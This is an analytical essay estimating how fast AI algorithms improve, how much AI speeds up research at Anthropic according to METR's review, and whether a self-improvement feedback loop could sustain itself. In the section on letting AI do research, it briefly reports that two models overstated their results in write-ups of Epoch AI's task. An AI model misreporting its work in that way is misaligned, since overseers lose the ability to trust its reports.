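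As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, roughly 600 times less than the estimated $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting software to chips and 8-fold from data. The split is a guess, but the factors must multiply to 600. Excluding the hardware factor leaves a 100-fold reduction in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

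### Is tenfold a fair description?

Most estimates suggest that pretraining algorithms improve closer to threefold a year than tenfold, and small-scale experiments suggest twofold or less. A tenfold yearly improvement is quite ordinary for catching up with an existing model, and may even be too low an estimate.

Counting all training at the frontier, including post-training, algorithms could be improving tenfold a year, but this hasn't been established. Tenfold is Ho's best guess, though he says his answer might change from day to day. The main reason to estimate well above threefold is that teaching models to reason at length improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as using ten times the compute. But that was one breakthrough, and tenfold growth would require something as valuable every year. Ho also points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years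 after GPT-2, so tenfold yearly progress would make its training methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, even though the two designs aren't very different.

The ECI can't show how fast algorithms improved, because the answer depends on how much training compute grew. The index implies that effective compute grew 8.6-fold. If training compute followed its usual trend, algorithms contributed only about twofold. But Ho wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute barely grew, algorithms contributed nearly all of the 8.6-fold growth.

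Under the input reading, algorithms need to improve much less than that. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and its figures for hardware and investment imply that algorithms contribute a factor of only 2.7.

### If compute stopped growing

If training runs stopped growing, existing methods would no longer become more valuable through scale, so efficiency would improve only when researchers found new ones.

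Patel and Han's 1.57-fold a year is the closest thing to a direct measurement of this, because they compared each year's methods at a fixed amount of compute. A more pessimistic figure comes from the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to changes that don't depend on scale. Over 11 years, that is just 9% a year, and Tadepalli includes it as the lowest of four estimates of efficiency growth. (It leaves out most improvements in data.)

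Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to work out how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which is 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. However, nearly all of the gains that remain at that fixed scale come from the switch to transformers, which a lab that already has them can't make again.

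Algorithmic progress also depends on compute for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute, and halving the growth of all research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, the projected date when AI can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moved from 2029 to 2033. But they assume that compute, rather than labour, limits research, so their model can't show whether many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

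The past may also be a poor guide to what researchers could still discover. Forethought suggests that some methods become useful, or even noticeable, only in very large training runs. If so, labs could still find improvements that nobody could have found in 2017, even if their compute stopped growing at today's level.

Pretraining efficiency at a fixed scale grows between 1.1- and 1.6-fold a year, so post-training would have to supply a further six- to ninefold each year for the total to reach tenfold. Nobody has measured how much post-training's gains so far depended on larger models. Forethought thinks a strong dependence is likely, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models often don't.

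## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research run from well under twofold to twelvefold. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The low figures mostly describe how fast a company's models improve, and the high ones describe how fast individual researchers feel they work. METR made the most thorough company-wide estimate during eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

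### Inside Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

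Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers *well-specified* tasks, where people can state in advance what success looks like and check whether a model achieved it. It is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

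The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. It could include unreleased models by dating them from the day most employees got access.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
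| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions behind the index. Different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 is probably an underestimate.

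Anthropic had reached similar numbers by itself. In its public risk report of August, it called the speed-up from AI significant but still short of twofold. In the private version of the same report, Brinsa writes, the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. (In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.)

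### When did the trend change?

Comparing two slopes requires a date at which the first one ends, and the choice of date can matter more than anything else in the analysis. In April 2026, Anthropic fitted bent lines to its index for the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, with the bend at two different models:

| Model at which the trend bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
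| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28× |

Moving the bend by less than three months more than doubles the apparent acceleration, though the models and their scores are the same.

Estimates of how much progress has sped up can depend heavily on the start date chosen for the new trend. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and then jumps 8 points in two months. A trend that starts just before the jump rises at 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the old pace. A trend that starts four months earlier includes 5 points of ordinary progress and rises at 26 points a year, or 1.7 times the old pace. Both calculations are correct, but the first would greatly overstate future progress if the jump was a one-off.

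The unreleased models' scores kept climbing at the faster rate, which makes it much harder to argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz says one could argue this, and it was a reasonable reading of the public models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's recent system cards, to 1.9.

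In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, still matches the data quite well. On that reading, part of the doubled pace is a one-time gain that Anthropic has already had. METR also warns that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later speed-up look larger.

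### Was it AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR is substantially uncertain about this estimate, but confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

AI probably didn't start the acceleration. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic said in April that the gains behind Mythos Preview came from human research. The people responsible told the company they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic's staff disagree about what is driving the acceleration now. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they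 now try far more ideas.

Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI benefited from earlier, rather than from AI assistance. Anthropic's slope on the public ECI roughly doubled in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's slope had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that increase, because they were too weak at the time. Each company has therefore had one doubling, at different times, and the industry's frontier has not sped up twice.

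I think this is the most serious challenge to the 80% figure. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer it, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or get better at reinforcement learning, without its total compute growing any faster. If AI assistance were the main cause, I would also expect OpenAI's trend to bend a second time, unless Anthropic gets much more out of its models than OpenAI does.

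METR may well have a good answer, because it saw separate data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each. But readers can't check it because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and described this as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help most in choosing between the two explanations. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

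METR had two possible conflicts of interest that affect how far its judgement can be trusted. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. I see no sign that either conflict changed the result. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

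### Why a doubled pace needs much faster researchers

In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Models could still be improving only twice as fast, because experiments have to wait for chips and faster research doesn't speed up the progress that comes from buying more chips.

Cotra used this gap to estimate researcher uplift from the doubled pace. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts. Her argument has three steps.

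The first separates algorithms from training compute. Let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from better algorithms, and suppose training compute keeps growing as before. If algorithmic progress becomes *k* times as fast, the overall pace changes by a factor of

$$(1-s) + k\,s$$

For the overall pace to double, algorithmic progress has to become *k* = 1 + 1/*s* times as fast, where *s* is the share of progress that algorithms normally supply. *k* is 3 if that share is half, and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

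In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, researchers need to become *k*² times as fast, or 4 to 9 times, for discovery to speed up *k* times.

Third, better algorithms get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. The number of human staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Because Anthropic has already had several months of accelerated progress, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold, but says it could plausibly be substantially more or less.

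The second step is the one I'd worry about most. The equal weights are a convenient assumption, and the answer changes a lot with the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to research labour:

| Elasticity | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |

In April, Anthropic assumed a much weaker link between uplift and overall progress. Its staff reported about fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview, and it estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times that, or about 40-fold uplift. That implies an elasticity of overall progress of only about 0.19, so the 12-fold uplift in the October polls would speed progress up by a factor of 1.6.

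Cotra finds it striking that her tenfold estimate is so close to the 12-fold figure from the polls. The match gives her estimate some support, but METR treats the polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. The rest of the calculation starts from the doubled pace, so it can't serve as separate evidence that AI caused the doubling. If the true cause was a late boost from reinforcement learning, the calculation gives a large uplift that nobody experienced.

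Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, works in the opposite direction. He starts from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026, and asks what it means for research. (He presents the result as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.)

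Suppose researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, AI multiplies the code they produce by *M*, and it doesn't help with anything else. In the simplest economic model, researcher uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With *β* at one half and *M* at eight, uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.8.

An obvious objection is that extra code may be nearly useless if thinking and planning don't keep up. Kwa allows for this with a number *σ*, which measures how well code can substitute for other research work. Surprisingly, it barely matters:

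| *σ* | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 (good substitute) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on coding once it becomes fast. To produce eight times as much code, AI must then have made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects almost cancel because eight is close to *e*², or 7.4. With a much larger increase in code, the uplift would depend heavily on *σ*.

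The estimate also depends on *β*, which Kwa set at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The formula gives 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

Kwa is more worried that a line of code may accomplish less than it used to. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value would reduce the real increase at Anthropic from 8-fold to about 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. But verbosity probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because code per person went from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and Kwa says the newer models aren't much wordier.

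People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Some of this code is useful, but much less so than the code people used to write by hand. He also thinks coding is more fun now, which could lead researchers to do more of it than their research needs. Taking all this into account, Kwa estimates the uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5. Help with other work would add to this. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.8 would become 3.2.

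Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity outside the AI labs by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). If 2.8 times the activity yields 1.3 times the releases, the elasticity is about 0.25, half of what Kwa assumes for research. At that rate, eight times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as much output. I wouldn't use this number for Anthropic, because a software release isn't a research result, but the study shows that counting code can greatly overstate how much work people finish.

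Kwa converts uplift into the pace of research with a formula that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. Under this formula, his uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Cotra's tenfold figure is much higher, partly because she counts training compute as a separate source of progress and allows for discoveries becoming harder. The two estimates also cover different periods, Kwa's the second quarter and Cotra's the autumn.

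### What people report about their own speed

Self-reported uplift has risen quickly:

| When | Who | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | heavy AI users at Anthropic | 2× (median) |
| March 2026 | engineers and researchers in METR's survey | 2× in value (median) |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff, with Mythos Preview | about 4× |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, with the best internal model | about 12× |

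The questions differed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. METR's (2026) survey asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR had expected this gap, because people who can do tasks quickly also do more tasks that matter less. In identically worded questions, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and forecast a 2.5-fold increase for March 2027.

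Commenters in wunan's thread on the forum LessWrong suspected from the start that Anthropic's November 2025 figures were inflated. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

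It's also unclear what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay calls this very unlikely for Mythos and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

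Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work can be wrong, as METR (2025) found in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

That trial tested the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, even if it no longer slows them down. Kwa thinks the misperception came partly from inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience. Still, someone who writes more code, enjoys it more and starts more projects can easily feel faster than they are.

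METR wanted to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but by then developers liked working with AI so much that METR couldn't run a proper randomised trial, as Kwa explains. Developers who refuse to do a task without AI drop out or hold back the tasks where AI helps most, so the remaining tasks understate its effect. Their refusal is some evidence that AI now helps, though it doesn't show how much. METR (2026) reported newer data on developers' speed that February, but no clean measurement has yet replaced the one from 2025.

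### Letting AI do the research

Another approach is to give AI a research problem and see how far it gets. The results have varied widely depending on how much of the research the AI had to do.

The best result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, which tests whether a model chooses good experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the model's own coding skill did not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

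If models are this good at choosing experiments in real projects, Cotra's second step needs adjusting. She holds experiment compute fixed and attributes the whole speed-up to labour, but experiments that are 2.3 times as informative are equivalent to 2.3 times as much compute. With her square roots, researchers would then need to be only 1.7 to 3.9 times as fast, instead of 4 to 9. I take this as a reason to distrust precise uplift figures, since nobody has shown that the advantage carries over from eight test tasks to a lab's largest projects.

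Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

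In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two whole research projects, based on questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents are now several months old. Still, the failure matches the one Epoch AI reported, in that agents can do a great deal of research work without producing a finding that experts accept.

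These results also match what METR heard at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI has caused most of the acceleration, it has done so mainly by helping people.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

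The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) argues that the measure as a whole doesn't test whether AI will outperform researchers. A model can lead many routine projects while people keep the few that determine how good the next model will be. A rising share is good evidence that researchers delegate more, but how much this speeds up progress also depends on how valuable the delegated work is, which Anthropic's percentage doesn't measure.

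### How far a doubled pace is from a tenfold one

METR's best estimate is that Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as in two earlier years. If "ten times better every year" refers to the pace of progress, one year would have to bring as much as ten earlier ones. On Anthropic's index, ten years at the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year would add 155 points. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, that gain would take more than five years. Even if the pace has tripled, the largest increase that METR would find unsurprising, it would take more than three.

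Another 2.3 doublings of the pace would close the gap, but each takes much more uplift than the last. In Cotra's model, a tenfold overall pace requires algorithms to improve 14.5 to 19 times as fast as they used to, because training compute still grows at its old rate. Squaring this gives an uplift of 210 to 360, compared with 4 to 9 for a doubled pace by the same method. These figures don't account for discoveries becoming harder, which would raise the requirement. More experiment compute, or better use of it, would lower it.

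A doubled pace would leave Anthropic far short of ten years' progress in one, but it could put the company well above "ten times a year" in Musk's sense of multiplied inputs. Doubling the speed of exponential growth squares the yearly factor, so effective compute that used to grow fourfold a year would grow 16-fold, and tenfold growth would become 100-fold. This assumes that each point on the index is worth the same multiple of effective compute as before.

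All of this concerns one company and tasks with clear answers. The industry's record on the public ECI showed no second acceleration up to the start of September 2026. On that index, Anthropic's faster progress has so far meant catching up with OpenAI and taking the lead. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Whether the pace doubles again depends on how much research each further improvement requires.

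## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Better AI models help with further research, but each improvement also makes the next one harder, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The loop sustains itself only if the help grows faster than the difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues express this comparison as a single number, which must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Their rough figures put it at a little over 0.5, but plausible changes to those figures raise it above 1.

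### Research without AI

They start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. The speed at which *A* rises, written with a dot, is

$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

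$$g_A = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Now suppose research effort never changes. What happens to growth depends on the elasticity of new discoveries to existing efficiency, which is 1 − *β*. This is how it works out if efficiency starts by growing at a rate of 100% a year:

| Elasticity | Growth rate at the start | When efficiency is 4× higher | When it is 16× higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 25% | growth fades |
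| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | growth stays steady |
| 1.5 | 100% | 200% | 400% | growth accelerates |

Fading growth doesn't stop. Efficiency still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Those industries have kept growing steadily only by continually increasing their research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress would fade if research effort stayed constant. Any self-sustaining acceleration therefore has to come from AI's contribution to research.

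### Adding AI's contribution

Better algorithms produce more capable models even if training compute stays the same, and more capable models add to research effort. Call capability *C*. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by *ε*<sub>C,A</sub> percent, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by *ε*<sub>R,C</sub> percent. Research effort then grows in proportion to *A* raised to the product of the two elasticities. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

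$$g_A \propto A^{\,\lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} - \beta}$$

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means

$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{\beta}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{effort's response to capability}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{capability's response to algorithms}} > 1$$

The product on the left is the strength of the loop. The condition doesn't include full automation, so full automation can't guarantee that the loop sustains itself.

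The return to research, *λ*/*β*, can be inferred from past growth. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate. For *g*<sub>A</sub> to stay constant, *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> must have grown as fast as *A*<sup>*β*</sup>, so *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (*A*) divided by the growth rate of research effort (*R*).

### What one point on the index has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year. They assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The return to research is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

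They measure capability with the ECI. Because ratios of ECI scores mean nothing, they define *C* as *e* raised to the score, which makes a one-point gain count the same anywhere on the scale. (The choice of unit cancels out of the final product.) Their slope of 6.5 points per unit of the logarithm of compute then serves as *ε*<sub>C,A</sub>, and *ε*<sub>R,C</sub> becomes the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition is

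$$1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon_{R,C} > 0.15$$

For the feedback loop to sustain itself, one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The estimate of how much each point has raised productivity so far starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported for Claude Mythos Preview, each point has raised productivity by about 9% (ln 4 / 16), and the loop has a strength of 0.56.

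At that strength, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.5. But with a return to research of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so without more staff or chips, the lab's progress would slow.

The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to human labour, which is one of the inputs to research. If labour counts for half, as in Cotra's calculation, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and each point is worth 4%. The uplift and the score also come from different models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 respectively.

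An average over the whole period could also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's staff polls don't clearly show such an increase for 2026. Reported uplift tripled between spring and October, while Anthropic's own version of the index probably rose by about 14 points, which is still only 8% a point (ln 3 / 14).

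In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists who developed the model call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### How easily the verdict reverses

Threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is mainly an estimate for pretraining. Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues don't run their calibration with that number, but it's easy to do. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to

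$$\frac{1}{2.1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.07$$

The observed 9% is now above the threshold, and the loop sustains itself. The same calculation for other growth rates gives:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop if a point is worth 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 7× | 1.8 | 9% | 1.0 |
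| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The verdict flips at about sevenfold a year, which is well inside the range of published estimates.

Tenfold growth fits poorly with the rest of the calibration, though. If algorithms improved tenfold and training compute grew 4.5-fold, a slope of 6.5 would imply a gain of almost 25 ECI points a year, but the record has risen by only 14. Either training compute has grown much less than usual, or effective compute adds fewer points than the slope implies.

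It's possible to sidestep this problem, because multiplying the slope by the growth rate of algorithms just gives the number of ECI points that algorithms contribute each year. With research inputs tripling, the strength of the loop is therefore

$$\frac{0.087 \times \text{ECI points a year from algorithms}}{\ln 3}$$

For the strength to reach 1, algorithms have to contribute 12.7 points a year, or about nine tenths of the total gain. If training compute followed its usual trend, algorithms contributed only 3.5 to 5 points, and the strength is 0.3 to 0.4. If training compute barely grew, as Ho suspected in February 2026, algorithms contributed nearly all 14 points, and the strength is 1.1. Whether the strength reaches 1 therefore depends on how much compute developers used to train their recent models.

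A skeptic can reply that research inputs have grown faster too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, in which the company said that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grow faster but algorithmic progress doesn't speed up, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

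A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so the increase may matter less than it seems. What counts in the model is each input's growth weighted by its share of research *spending*, and OpenAI hasn't published that for coding inference. Three invented cases show the effect on the 7% threshold:

| Coding inference as a share of research spending | Yearly growth in research effort | Threshold per ECI point |
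|---|---|---|
| rose from 0.01% to 1% | 3.1× | 7.5% |
| rose from 0.1% to 10% | 3.7× | 8.7% |
| rose from 0.5% to 50% | 8× | 14% |

In the middle case, the threshold almost exactly equals the observed value of a point, so the loop is on the boundary between fading and accelerating. One weakness of the reply is that it compares different periods. Ho's tenfold estimate, published in February, describes earlier models, while most of the increase in coding inference came later. A fair test would compare algorithms and inputs over the same months.

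### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

Naam cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop's strength, but he finds the loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, while their figures imply that it is too weak by less than a factor of two. A lower estimate of how much AI helps is enough to explain the difference. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With the other factors unchanged, each ECI point would then raise research effort by 1.5 to 3%, and 16 points would have raised it 1.3- to 1.6-fold instead of fourfold.

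Several estimates of AI's contribution fall in or near that range. OpenAI's researchers each ran 1.6 times as many experiments, and Naam takes OpenAI's data as a sign that the feedback loop is weak. Redwood Research guessed that Mythos made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as productive. Naam's figure is therefore reasonable as a measure of finished research, rather than of how fast people feel they work. He adds that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

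Cunningham and colleagues suggest a separate way to estimate the value of an ECI point, and it also points to a weak loop. The method multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a measure of the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Older data put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI for a point to be worth 15%. At 0.15, it couldn't reach the threshold even by spending its whole budget that way. The data come from two unrelated studies of earlier models, so this is only a rough check.

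A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Let *G*₀ be the growth rate of effective compute that a lab would achieve through more staff and chips alone, and *s* the strength of the loop. The loop turns any growth *G* into further growth of *sG*, so once the pace has settled,

$$G = G_0 + sG, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad G = \frac{G_0}{1-s}$$

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
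|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1× |
| 0.2 | 1.25× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.56 | 2.3× |
| 0.9 | 10× |
| 1 or more | no limit in the model |

This assumes that staff and chips keep growing at their old rates and that the strength of the feedback doesn't change. If "ten times better" refers to the pace of progress, the loop doesn't need to sustain itself. A strength of 0.9 would be enough to bring ten years of progress in one, but only while the lab kept adding staff and chips.

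The same calculation works for METR's findings at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, and would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI, then AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. That corresponds to a strength of 0.4, which is higher than Naam's estimate but well below 1. The true strength is higher if the pace hasn't settled yet, and lower if reinforcement learning caused much of what METR attributes to AI.

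### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to adding up research effort as a single quantity. In a model like Jones's, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That would mean that some number of first-year computer science students, or of copies of a mediocre AI model, would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

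Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of which a lab must complete. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks quickly, but the lab still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

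For efficiency, Tadepalli again compares logarithms, dividing the log of 2.5-fold yearly growth by the log of the roughly 2.4-fold growth in research staff. The result is 1.07, just above the 1 that the loop needs. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon covers about 60% of the work AI couldn't do before. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms, Tadepalli gets 3.45, far above 1.

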